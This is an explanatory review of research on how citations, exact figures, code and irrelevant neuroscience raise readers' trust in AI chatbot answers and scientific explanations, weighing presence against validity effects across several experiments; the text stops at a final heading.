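# How citations, code and precise figures raise reader trust regardless of validity

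## What does it mean to trust an answer because it looks supported?

A sign of rigor is a visible feature of a text, such as a citation, formula, exact figure or block of code, that suggests someone has established a claim carefully. Scientific papers have long had these features, and AI chatbots and search engines now put them into everyday answers. Psychologists and computer scientists study how they change what readers believe. A citation looks much the same whether or not the cited page backs the sentence beside it, so a reader can trust an unsupported answer because it looks supported.

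Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether exercise protects the heart and gets the following reply. The reply, the study and the figures are invented.

> Yes. Regular exercise cuts the risk of cardiovascular disease by 47.3% (Northfield Heart Cohort, 2019). The figure follows from the disease rates in the two groups:

```python
inactive = 0.110
active = 0.058
print(round(100 * (inactive - active) / inactive, 1))  # 47.3
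```

The citation supports the claim only if the Northfield study exists, deals with exercise and heart disease, and contains this finding. A citation can meet one of these conditions and fail the next. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of biomedical research questions for testing AI agents, therefore checks both whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) separates relevance from factual support, which requires the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates to match the source. The two are easy to confuse, and the AI judges in that work disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on the right topic but had the wrong facts.

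Support also comes in degrees. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes surveys of scientific literature, defines full support as support for every material assertion in a claim, and partial support as support for only some of the claim or for a weaker version of it. *SemanticCite* (2025), a tool for checking citations, gives an example of the weaker version that is much like the invented sentence. A writer claims that exercise "guarantees" a 50% reduction in risk, while the source reports reductions of up to 50% in some studies, with varying results. Whether that citation passes depends on whether partial support counts, and *InsightRAG* counts it when reporting a single rate.

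The decimal in 47.3% implies a measurement precise enough to distinguish 47.3 from 46 or 49. If the Northfield data fit any reduction between 30% and 60%, the decimal adds no information and "roughly half" would be a fairer description. The percentage also doesn't show the starting rate. The share of people with disease fell from 11.0% to 5.8%, which is a relative reduction of 47.3% and an absolute reduction of 5.2 percentage points.

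The code runs and prints 47.3, so the arithmetic is right. But whoever wrote it typed in the two rates by hand, and it would also run on made-up ones. To support the claim, the code would need to take its rates from the study and apply a suitable calculation to them. If the active group was younger, for instance, simply comparing the two rates would attribute some of the benefit of youth to exercise.

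A sign of support, such as a citation, is valid if it actually supports the claim it accompanies. The same paper can therefore be a valid citation for one sentence and an invalid one for the next.

### Trust and reliance

Trust here means a reader's belief that an answer is correct, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Many researchers also use the word for a broader attitude towards a whole system. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, start from John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Someone can trust a system in this sense and still doubt one of its answers.

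Reliance is acting on an answer, for example by adopting it as one's own. It often accompanies trust, but either can occur without the other. A person in a hurry may use an answer they half believe because they have nothing better, and a person who believes an answer may still not act on it because a mistake would be too serious. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on AI advice about personal and moral matters, cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system.

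Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in high-stakes decisions and the loss of users' skills among the harms of overreliance on language models.

These definitions leave a problem for measurement, because a reader who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times in ten will make the right choice nine times in ten without having judged anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, and 20 of them addressed this problem by having people decide, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. The most useful cases are those where the person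 and the system disagree at first, because they show whether people switch when they were wrong and the system was right, and whether they keep their answer when the reverse is true. When the two agree from the start, a correct final answer shows little about how the person used the advice.

### The same claim in three versions

To find out whether readers respond to actual support or only to its appearance, a researcher needs to present the same claim with no sign of support, with an invalid one and with a valid one. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested citations this way. The 303 participants asked their own questions and received answers from ChatGPT with no citation, one citation or five. The links came either from a web search on that answer or at random from the searches for other people's questions.

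The presence effect is the change in trust when an invalid sign is added to a claim that had none. The validity effect is the difference in trust between a claim with a valid sign and the same claim with an invalid one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that readers rate an answer 6.0 out of 10 with no citation, 6.8 with an irrelevant one and 7.0 with a relevant one. The presence effect is 6.8 − 6.0 = 0.8, and the validity effect is 7.0 − 6.8 = 0.2. In this example, a relevant citation raises trust by 1.0, and an irrelevant one produces four fifths of that gain.

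Readers who responded only to validity would give quite different ratings. An irrelevant citation would leave their rating at 6.0, the same as with no citations, or lower it if they took the citation as a warning about the answer.

| Readers (invented ratings) | No citation | Irrelevant citation | Relevant citation | Presence effect | Validity effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved mostly by presence | 6.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
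| Moved only by validity | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Take a bad citation as a warning | 6.0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

All three groups give the same ratings to the version with no citation and the version with a relevant one, so an experiment that compared only those two would find a gain of 1.0 in each group and could not distinguish the groups. If the experiment instead left out the version with no citation, the researcher would see the first group rate an irrelevant citation 0.2 lower than a relevant one. The researcher might correctly conclude that readers notice bad sources, but would miss that this group still rated a bad source above none.

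If each average in the first row has a margin of error of 0.3 and comes from different people, the margin on a difference between two averages is about 0.4. The presence effect of 0.8 is clearly above zero, but the validity effect could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6. Failing to detect a difference between good and bad citations therefore doesn't show that the difference is tiny.

Results also depend heavily on which invalid citations a study uses. A link taken at random from another question may look out of place as soon as the reader sees its address, but a fabricated reference with a plausible title looks normal at least until the reader tries to open it. Crude fakes would probably shrink the presence effect, since readers can easily spot them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used hallucinated, broken or otherwise invalid references alongside accurate ones. *Search Arena*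 (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, sorts citations into supporting, irrelevant and contradicting. Studies also define "valid" differently. Ding and colleagues counted a top search result for the answer as valid, a looser standard than requiring the page to contain everything the answer asserts.

It can be reasonable to trust a claim more because it has a link. A reader who has not opened the link cannot know whether it is valid, but if cited claims are true more often than uncited ones, the link's presence is some evidence that the claim is true.

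### Why the answer must sometimes be wrong

The three versions show what changes readers' trust, but not whether the change does harm. Suppose every answer in the invented experiment was correct. The irrelevant citation then raised readers' trust in a true answer from 6.0 to 6.8. They had a poor reason to trust it more, but nobody ended up with a false belief about the question. Ding and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's answers as they came, without varying correctness, so their design can show that citations change trust, but not how often people overrelied on the answers.

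A valid citation does not guarantee a right answer either. If a chatbot faithfully repeats a false claim from an outdated page, the citation is valid because the page contains the claim. A source can also be accurate and on topic but contradict the answer that cites it. That citation is invalid by the definition above, yet it is the most useful link a reader could have, provided they open it.

The remedy is to vary an answer's correctness independently of its signs of support. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, using questions whose answers they could look up. Each reply from their fictional chatbot was correct or incorrect, with or without an explanation, and with or without clickable sources. They did not include deliberately bad sources, so their design distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but not valid citations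 from invalid ones. Testing both takes six versions of each claim: a correct and an incorrect answer, each with no sign, an invalid sign or a valid sign.

Studies of trust have to account for whether answers are correct in their analysis as well as their design. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions, 75 of them correctly, and readers adopt 60% of its answers whether right or wrong. They adopt 45 right answers and reject 10 wrong ones, so they finish with 55 correct. If citations raise adoption to 70% for right and wrong answers alike, readers adopt 52.5 right answers and reject 7.5 wrong ones on average, and finish with 60 correct. Their accuracy rises by five points, but they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they accept 17.5 wrong answers instead of 15. If the chatbot were right only a quarter of the time, the same citations would lower readers' accuracy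 by five points.

### What the usual measures capture

Experiments on signs of rigor use a handful of outcome measures, several of which are called trust. In two examples that Scharowski and colleagues give from research on AI explanations, one team defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, and another measured it with a survey scale. Two such experiments can seem to contradict each other because they measured different things.

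Trust ratings come closest to measuring the belief itself. Ding and colleagues used a single slider from 1 to 10. Li and Aral asked people how much they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with five statements about whether the response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, then combined the replies into one score. That score could rise if references made an answer seem more complete, even if they didn't make it seem more accurate. Kim and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their own final answers, which is different from trusting the chatbot. Someone who opens a source, finds that the chatbot is wrong and gives the opposite answer will report high confidence while disagreeing with the chatbot.

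Agreement records whether the reader's final answer matches the system's, so it includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Researchers can exclude them by counting only people who first gave a different answer and then switched to the system's. For numerical questions, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. Someone who guesses 100, sees the system's 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. Most of these measures come from tasks with a fixed right answer and a choice to accept or reject the advice. As Raees and Papangelis point out, they fit less well when a chatbot writes several paragraphs and a reader keeps two sentences.

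Readers may rate an answer higher without becoming more likely to use it. A citation that raises the average rating from 6.0 to 6.8 may change few decisions if readers use any answer they would rate above 5, but many if higher stakes lead them to require at least 6.5. Scharowski and colleagues describe the link between trust and reliance as probabilistic, with workload, self-confidence and task risk also playing a part.

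Li and Aral asked participants whether they would share the response with a friend who was interested in the topic. They acknowledge that participants' answers probably reflect the information's value to the friend as well as trust, but argue that this value is constant when two groups see identical text under different labels. That argument works for their comparison of AI search with ordinary search, but less well for references, because links give the friend something extra to read.

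Developers rank and train language models using large numbers of preference votes, each a choice between two answers to the same question. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that the reason behind a vote is generally unknown, perhaps even to the voter. Two answers that differ in their citations usually also differ in length and content, so Hou and colleagues adjust for both statistically. A vote is also relative, because a reader may distrust both answers and still pick one.

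Clicks are the hardest sign of trust to interpret. Ding and colleagues tracked whether participants hovered the mouse over a citation, which revealed its web address, and treated this as monitoring. They drew on the philosopher Annette Baier, for whom trusting someone involves not keeping watch over them, so they took checking as a sign of doubt. But people also open links because an answer interests them, and Li and Aral took more clicking as a sign of trust in the AI's results. Kim and colleagues logged source clicks together with each participant's final answer, so their data can show whether people who opened a source went on to reject a wrong reply.

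## Do citations raise trust in AI answers even when they are wrong or irrelevant?

Two randomised experiments found that citations raise trust in AI answers by a small amount. It is less certain that bad citations raise trust as much as good ones, though this is the claim people usually repeat.

The claim matters because bad citations are common. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of chatbots that search the web, reports that 30.6% of citations distort their sources and 27.1% point to sources unsuited to the subject. A citation that distorts its source still leads to a real page, so a reader has to compare the page with the answer to notice the problem. Most of the invalid citations in the experiments below are less subtle.

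### Random links in place of relevant ones

Ding and colleagues ran their experiment on 13 March 2024 through Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. Each person asked GPT-4 ten questions and got answers of up to three sentences. The researchers assigned 108 people to see no citations, 96 to see one and 101 to see five. These groups add up to 305, although the paper gives 303 participants. Among the people who saw citations, 110 got relevant links and 87 got random ones.

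Each citation appeared as a bracketed number after the answer, so relevant and random citations looked the same until the reader hovered over them and saw the web address.

Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Both citation groups were significantly above the group without citations, but the difference between one and five citations was too small to detect. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a gain of 0.4 is about a sixth of a standard deviation. The type of question mattered about as much, since people rated answers to fact-based questions 0.37 higher than answers to other questions. The citation groups also waited slightly longer for their answers because the software ran a web search only for them, though this difference was probably minor.

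Ding and colleagues separated the effects of relevant and random citations with a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others fixed. Having citations added 0.394 to the rating, and having random ones subtracted 0.268. Taken at face value, random citations still raise the rating by 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126, so the presence effect would be about 0.13 and the validity effect about 0.27.

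The paper's abstract states that the increase in trust held even when the citations were random. Testing that claim requires comparing all the answers with random citations to all the answers without citations, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. It reports one only for answers whose citations the participants had checked. Answers with checked random citations averaged 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The margin of error is about 0.4 points either way, so the test can't rule out a gain of 0.2. It also compares a selected group, the answers that participants chose to check, with every answer in the group without citations.

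The 0.13 estimate for random citations doesn't fit the raw averages. If relevant citations added 0.394 and random ones 0.126, the citation groups together should be about 0.28 above the group without citations, but they were 0.41 above it. The regression's adjustment for age, education and other characteristics shouldn't matter that much, because random assignment should already have made the groups similar on these. The variable for random citations may also have been 1 for some people who saw no citations, which is possible because the paper describes the design as three numbers of citations crossed with two kinds. If the gap between random and relevant is 0.268 and the raw averages are right, random citations raised trust by about 0.26 rather than 0.13.

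### Three thousand ratings from 303 people

The published analysis code runs an ordinary regression on about 3,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Each person gave about ten ratings, and some people rate everything 9 while others rarely go above 6. When a group happens to include a few more generous raters, all of their ratings raise its average.

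The size of the correction depends on ρ, the share of the variation in ratings that lies between people rather than between one person's answers. With ten ratings per person, the variance of a difference between groups grows by a factor of 1 + 9ρ. If ρ were 0.2, that factor would be 2.8, and standard errors would grow by its square root, about 1.7. The effect of having citations would then lie between roughly 0.10 and 0.69, still above zero. The penalty for random links would lie between −0.55 and +0.02, so it could be zero.

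There is another reason to doubt that penalty. A random link could put readers off only after they saw its address, and participants hovered over a citation in 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had one. For those checks to produce an average gap of 0.268 across all the answers, each would have had to lower the rating by about 2.7 points. But the checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations.

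Ding and colleagues compared each participant's ratings on the three questions before a check with those on the three after it and found no significant change, so there was no clear sign that one bad link made people distrust the chatbot's later answers. It seems more likely that the 87 people who got random links happened to be a bit less trusting than the 110 who got relevant ones.

If so, most of the 0.268 doesn't come from the citations being valid, and the effect of having citations could be closer to 0.4 than to 0.13. This is because readers in both groups saw only the number in brackets in nine answers out of ten. The abstract's claim about random citations may well be true, but mainly because so few people looked at where the links went.

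The study counted hovering over a citation as checking it. Hovering shows a link's address but not the page's contents, so a reader who hovered over a relevant link learned at most that it led to a plausible website. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered at least once, including 24 of the 96 with one citation and 59 of the 101 with five. Five citations give readers more to be curious about, but they are also easier to brush with the mouse, and some hovers may have been accidental. Men, liberals and people living in cities checked more often, and checking didn't become rarer as participants moved through their ten questions.

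People who checked an answer also rated it lower. Ding and colleagues took this as support for their view that checking is a sign of doubt, but the same correlation would appear if seeing an odd address caused the doubt. Under either reading, it is strange that participants with random links checked significantly less than those with relevant links, since nobody can know that a link is random before hovering over it. Some may have given up after the first odd address. Otherwise, the participants in the two groups differed by chance, which would be more evidence that such differences affect these figures.

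### Broken links in Google's answers

Li and Aral had many more participants and gave everyone the same answers. In January 2024 they collected Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results, for nine search queries. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four included how often adults need vaccines and what governments can do about inflation.

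Between 20 March and 2 April 2024, 4,927 US participants each rated all nine responses. Li and Aral randomly assigned them to six groups. The relevant comparison is between the 785 people who saw the responses with clickable references and the 814 who saw the same text without them. The other groups saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result, or with additions such as uncertainty highlighting. The trust score is the average of the five ratings described earlier, on a scale from 1 to 7.

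References raised trust by 0.091 points (95% CI 0.05 to 0.13) and willingness to share by 0.121 points (95% CI 0.06 to 0.18). Both effects are small. The gain in trust is about 0.08 standard deviations, half the gain in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

These standard errors also treat one person's nine ratings as independent. To avoid that assumption, Li and Aral randomly reassigned participants to groups in the data 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the one they observed. This happened 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Both effects are still significant at the usual 5% level, but the evidence is much weaker than the original standard errors suggest. Working backwards from the 3.0%, the margin of error should be about twice as wide, which puts the effect on trust between 0.01 and 0.17.

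Doubling the margins of error in the same way for Ding and colleagues would put the effect of having citations between about 0.04 and 0.75. The two experiments used different tasks, so this is only a rough guide. Still, both results look more like fairly good evidence of a small effect than the near-certainty that "p < 0.001" implies.

Li and Aral tested whether the validity of references affected trust within the group that saw references. For seven of the nine responses, they made a second version with one reference replaced by a bad one, and each participant saw the second version of three randomly chosen responses. Trust was 0.021 lower for the versions with a bad reference (standard error 0.014), and willingness to share was 0.008 lower (standard error 0.026). Neither difference is significant, and Li and Aral conclude that the increase in trust is "unaffected by whether the references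 and links are valid or invalid".

It is too strong to say that valid and invalid references have the same effect on trust. The published standard error gives a range from a penalty of about 0.05 for a bad reference to a very small gain. The reshuffling method gives a p-value of 0.41, which implies a wider range, from a penalty of 0.07 to a gain of 0.03. References as a whole raised trust by only 0.091, so a penalty of 0.07 would cancel most of the benefit. To show that the effects are the same, a researcher has to decide in advance how small a difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole range falls within that limit. The data do rule out a large penalty, since both ranges stay below a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

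The bad references were also a weak test, because only one link changed in each altered response. In five of the seven responses the replacement was a broken link, which looks normal until someone clicks it. In the other two it was a working link to an irrelevant page, and there the estimated penalty was 0.009 with a standard error of 0.066, which is too imprecise to be useful. Participants who saw references made about a third of a click more per page than those who didn't and stayed about six seconds longer. The researchers also checked whether people would notice a bad reference in the first response they read, when they were paying most attention, but those who got one there did not rate that response or the later ones significantly lower.

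References significantly raised both trust and willingness to share on three of the nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. They did not do so on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Because the average effect was so small, some topics would miss significance by chance, but a further test suggested that the effect on trust really does differ between topics. The gains were also larger among people without a college degree and among Democrats.

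References significantly raised trust in one wrong answer, Google's response about inflation, though Li and Aral say little about it. The answer recommended increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Li and Aral left this topic out of their comparison of valid and invalid references because it had no valid version, but they kept it in their comparison of references and no references. This is the closest either experiment comes to showing what people worry about, that a faulty citation can make a false statement more believable. But the test was accidental and involved a single response, and references did not significantly raise trust in the vaccine response, which also misreported its source.

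### Votes between two chatbots

*Search Arena* comes closer to ordinary use. Visitors to a website typed any request, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots that search the web, and could vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

The researchers analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and predicts the winner from the difference:

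log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference between the two answers on some feature)

A positive β means that users tend to prefer the answer with more of the feature, after allowing for which chatbots wrote the two answers. β was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for answer length.

To test whether validity mattered, the researchers had a language model split answers into claims, open the page cited for each one, and label the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. They did this for only about 800 conversations because it was expensive. The number of supporting citations had a β of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a β of 0.27. If two chatbots were evenly matched, a one-unit advantage in the normalised difference on either measure would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting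 citations had no significant effect.

This result does not establish that an irrelevant citation persuades users almost as well as a supporting one, because the citations were not assigned at random. An answer that covers more ground makes more claims and so contains more citations of both kinds. Suppose answer A has eight supporting citations and four irrelevant ones, and answer B is half as long, with four and two. A voter who picks A because it is more thorough pushes up both coefficients, even without looking at a citation. Users of the site did prefer longer answers, and the paper describes adding the three citation counts to the model without describing an adjustment for length at the same step. The researchers call the analysis "purely correlational" and leave causal tests to future work.

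Labelling errors could also account for some of the similarity between the two coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27. When the researchers inspected irrelevant citations, they found invented connections, loosely related pages and claims that departed subtly from the source. A voter would have to read carefully to catch many of these, and a language model will mislabel some citations. Each error, in either direction, makes the two groups more alike and pushes their coefficients together.

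The votes show that users did not noticeably avoid answers with irrelevant citations, and they cover real requests in about 70 languages, which an experiment with nine fixed queries can't do. Users did respond to which sites were cited. They favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and were less likely to favour answers that cited Wikipedia, possibly because its articles are broad and sometimes out of date for news. So people may notice a website's name much more readily than they check whether the page supports the sentence.

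### Real sources and honest warnings

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested whether information about sources helps people choose the better of two answers. For each of 30 questions from an existing test set for conversational search, they generated a good answer from relevant documents and a weaker one, either from a partly relevant document or from the language model without any documents. Participants said which answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation. One listed supporting passages for the whole answer, another linked individual statements to passages, and the third named aspects of the topic that the answer had left out.

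Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before the explanations and in 165 afterwards. Of the 69 switches from the weaker answer to the better one, 27 came after participants saw links for individual statements, 23 after they saw a list of sources and 19 after they learned what was missing.

All the explanations were true, including those for the weak answers. When an answer came from the model's memory, a notice that it had no traceable origin replaced the list of sources. Participants could have switched because of the sources beside the good answer or the warning beside the weak one, and the design can't separate the two. No one saw an invalid source, so the experiment doesn't measure a presence effect or a validity effect. It shows that people use honest information about sources when it appears next to the answer, unlike the hidden addresses in Ding and colleagues'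 experiment.

Łajewska and Balog also report that source attribution had the strongest effect on trust, but only for factual or technical questions. They base this on participants' written comments. Some said subjective questions didn't need sources, while others said they couldn't verify an answer's numbers without citations. This pattern is plausible and worth testing, but the study wasn't designed to test it. The researchers mostly chose factual questions for the source explanations, so there was no matching set of subjective ones, and in the counts above, links for individual statements caused the most switching. The sample was also small, with only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

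Few other experiments from 2025 and 2026 have varied whether a citation is valid. Woojin Park and a co-author at Seoul National University varied whether the citation matched the answer and whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty in words, then measured what people adopted and what they verified. The design is close to the right one, but the study was a pilot with six participants, too few to estimate either effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) examines how sources affect perceived accuracy and trust on topics from everyday queries to high-stakes medical ones, a wider range than Li and Aral's public-affairs questions.

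Experiments with genuine sources instead test whether people decide better when they have something to check. Kim and colleagues point out that a link can reduce overreliance if people click it to verify the answer, and increase it if they take the link itself as a sign of credibility.

### How large the two effects are

Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral directly report the effect of having citations at all. For Ding and colleagues, it has to be calculated from the published figures. For Li and Aral, we can roughly estimate how much the altered responses gained over responses with no references. The average gain of 0.091 covers nine responses, including three altered ones that were each rated about 0.021 lower than the unaltered ones, so the unaltered responses gained about 0.10 and the altered ones about 0.08.

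| Study | Presence effect (invalid citation against none) | Validity effect (valid citation against invalid) |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, trust from 1 to 10 | About 0.13 from the regression or 0.26 from the raw averages; no direct test on all answers | 0.27, but probably inflated by chance differences between participants |
| Li and Aral, trust from 1 to 7 | About 0.08, for a response with one bad reference | 0.02, and plausibly anywhere from −0.03 to 0.07 |
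| *Search Arena*, votes | Not measurable; more irrelevant citations went with more votes (β = 0.27) | Not measurable; the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations differ by 0.02 |
| Łajewska and Balog, choice between two answers | Not measurable, since every source was genuine | Not measurable, for the same reason |

The presence effect is between 1% and 3% of each scale's range in both experiments. That is too small to convince a sceptical reader, though it could change some close decisions. The size of the validity effect is less certain. Ding and colleagues estimate that it is larger than the presence effect, while Li and Aral estimate that it is about a quarter as large. Li and Aral's estimate deserves more weight because they had more participants and compared each participant's ratings of good and bad versions, which removes the differences between generous and strict raters.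 But it covers only the effect of a single bad link, usually a broken one, and not the effect of a response in which every citation leads to a real page that doesn't support it.

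## Do irrelevant science and meaningless formulas make an explanation more convincing?

Irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of human behaviour seem slightly better to people who don't know the field, and dozens of experiments taken together support this. There is much less evidence on formulas and charts. A meaningless equation improved the ratings of research abstracts in one experiment. A chart that added no information made a drug look more effective in a few small experiments, but not in four larger ones.

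The signs of rigor in these experiments are nearly always invalid by design, so the experiments measure the effect of their presence more directly than the work on AI citations does. Their weakness is that many of them asked readers how satisfying an explanation was, which is not quite the same as asking whether they believed it.

### Seductive details and seductive allure

Seductive details are interesting but irrelevant additions to a text that people are trying to learn from. Garner, Gillingham and White introduced the term in 1989, when they found that readers of a passage about insects recalled fewer of its main points if it also contained lively but unimportant facts. In *How Seductive Details Do Their Damage* (1998), Harp and Mayer gave students a text on how lightning forms. Students whose copy included interesting facts about lightning strikes remembered less of the explanation and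 did worse on problems that required them to apply it.

Sundararajan and Adesope (2020) combined 68 such comparisons in *Keep It Coherent* and found an average learning loss of a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.33). An average learner who read the extra details would score about as well as someone at the 37th percentile of the learners who didn't.

These experiments test what people learn, but not whether they believe the text. The seductive allure of neuroscience is the finding that people rate an explanation of behaviour more highly when it mentions the brain, even if the mention explains nothing. One irrelevant sentence could both reduce what a reader learns and make the explanation more satisfying.

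### The 2008 experiments

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, wrote four explanations for each of 18 findings from psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, so someone who knows the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people do when the true figure is 50%. In paraphrase, the four explanations were:

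| | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | People find it hard to take the viewpoint of someone who knows less, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |
| With neuroscience | Brain scans trace the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take another viewpoint, and so on. | Brain scans trace the effect to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know, and so on. |

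The bad explanation restates the finding without giving a cause. The neuroscience doesn't give one either, because knowing which part of the brain is active doesn't explain why people guess too high. No version contained relevant neuroscience, so the experiment can't measure whether relevance makes a difference. But the researchers varied the quality of the explanation separately from the neuroscience, much as an experiment on chatbots should vary whether the answer is right.

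Eighty-one people with no background in neuroscience rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. Without neuroscience, good explanations averaged 0.86 and bad ones −0.73. Adding irrelevant neuroscience barely changed the average for good explanations (0.90) but raised the average for bad ones to 0.16, which cut the gap between them from 1.59 points to 0.74.

The researchers repeated this with 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. The students also rated bad explanations higher when they mentioned the brain. The experts didn't, and they rated good explanations lower when these contained irrelevant neuroscience.

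### Neuroscience or extra words?

The explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without, and people tend to like longer explanations. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, which discusses the same effect, lists other features that readers like, including more causes and a label that names the phenomenon without explaining it.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues controlled for length by padding the explanations that had no neuroscience. Extra social psychology didn't raise the ratings, while extra neuroscience did. But readers may have given the padded explanations lower ratings because the padding seemed less relevant than the neuroscience. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, therefore made short versions with neuroscience as well as long versions without it. They used four of the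 18 findings and collected ratings from 204 undergraduates and 177 paid online workers.

Adding neuroscience to explanations raised their average rating from 0.11 to 0.34, and making them longer raised it from 0.12 to 0.34. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, so neuroscience and length each had about a third as much effect as quality. Weisberg and colleagues conclude that length does not explain the appeal of neuroscience, and their data support this.

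However, length may account for about half of the 2008 result. That experiment compared long explanations that contained neuroscience with short ones that didn't, so its gap combined the effects of length and neuroscience. In the 2015 data, those two effects were 0.23 and 0.22 points, which add up to 0.45, close to the gap of about 0.47 among the 2008 novices. The samples and the set of findings differed, so the match may be partly luck.

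The most striking result in 2008 was that neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones, but the statistical model that best fitted the 2015 ratings included no such effect. In 2015, adding neuroscience clearly raised ratings for two of the four findings, and its effect on the other two was close to zero or slightly negative. One of those two was a finding about attention. Its neuroscience stood in a separate sentence, and Weisberg and colleagues suspect that this made the irrelevance easier to spot.

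The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, criticised a later study of articles about education for not controlling for length. The versions with neuroscience were again longer, and they also had more pictures.

### Choosing between two explanations

Weisberg and colleagues also showed 260 people a good and a bad explanation side by side and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option. People chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did.

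In that last case, neuroscience lowered people's accuracy by about 12 points, but they still picked the good explanation more than half the time, compared with a third for someone guessing among three options. The drop came mainly from the undergraduates. For the online workers, the difference between these mixed pairs and the pairs without neuroscience was not significant.

If mentioning the brain makes any explanation, good or bad, slightly more convincing, that is enough to produce this result when only the bad explanation mentions it. The same is true of citations when only the worse of two chatbot answers has them.

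Participants also had to justify their choices in a sentence or two. Of the justifications that mentioned the brain, 84% cited it as a strength of the explanation. One person wrote that "brain scans and timing seem more accurate". A minority complained that naming the frontal lobes explained nothing.

In their last experiment, Weisberg and colleagues compared plain references to the brain, such as "brain scans" and "visual area", with technical ones, such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Participants rated the technical versions no higher, so the vocabulary doesn't seem to be what people like. They rated both versions higher than explanations without neuroscience, but this comparison is weaker because the ratings for those explanations came from the earlier experiment on length. That experiment had no attention check, while the new one excluded 50 of 220 people for failing one.

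Jargon may matter more when the plain version has nothing scientific in it. In one such case, Haard, Slater and Long found that people rated unproven remedies such as shark cartilage as more beneficial when the description contained terms like "angiogenesis inhibitor", as Aner Tal reports in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the neuroscience experiment, by contrast, even the plain version mentioned brain scans.

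### Pictures of brains

The claim that reached the widest audience came from McCabe and Castel, who reported in 2008 that a picture of a brain scan made an accompanying article more credible. Other researchers struggled to repeat this result. After failing to build on it themselves, Michael, Newman and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They combined their results with the original data and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article.

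Farah and Hook (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"* and also found little support for the effect. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues added a brain image to explanations that already contained irrelevant neuroscience. The neuroscience text raised ratings, but the image did not raise them further.

Weisberg and colleagues also count a 2011 study by Keehner and colleagues among the failed replications, but that study couldn't have tested the original claim. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, a paper on whether neuroscience changes how people see addiction, points out that Keehner and colleagues compared several kinds of brain image with each other and had no group that saw no image.

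Experiments with mock jurors give mixed results. Tal reports that Greene and Cahill found brain images reduced recommendations for a death sentence. Several other teams found that such evidence had little or no effect on verdicts.

### Sixty experiments together

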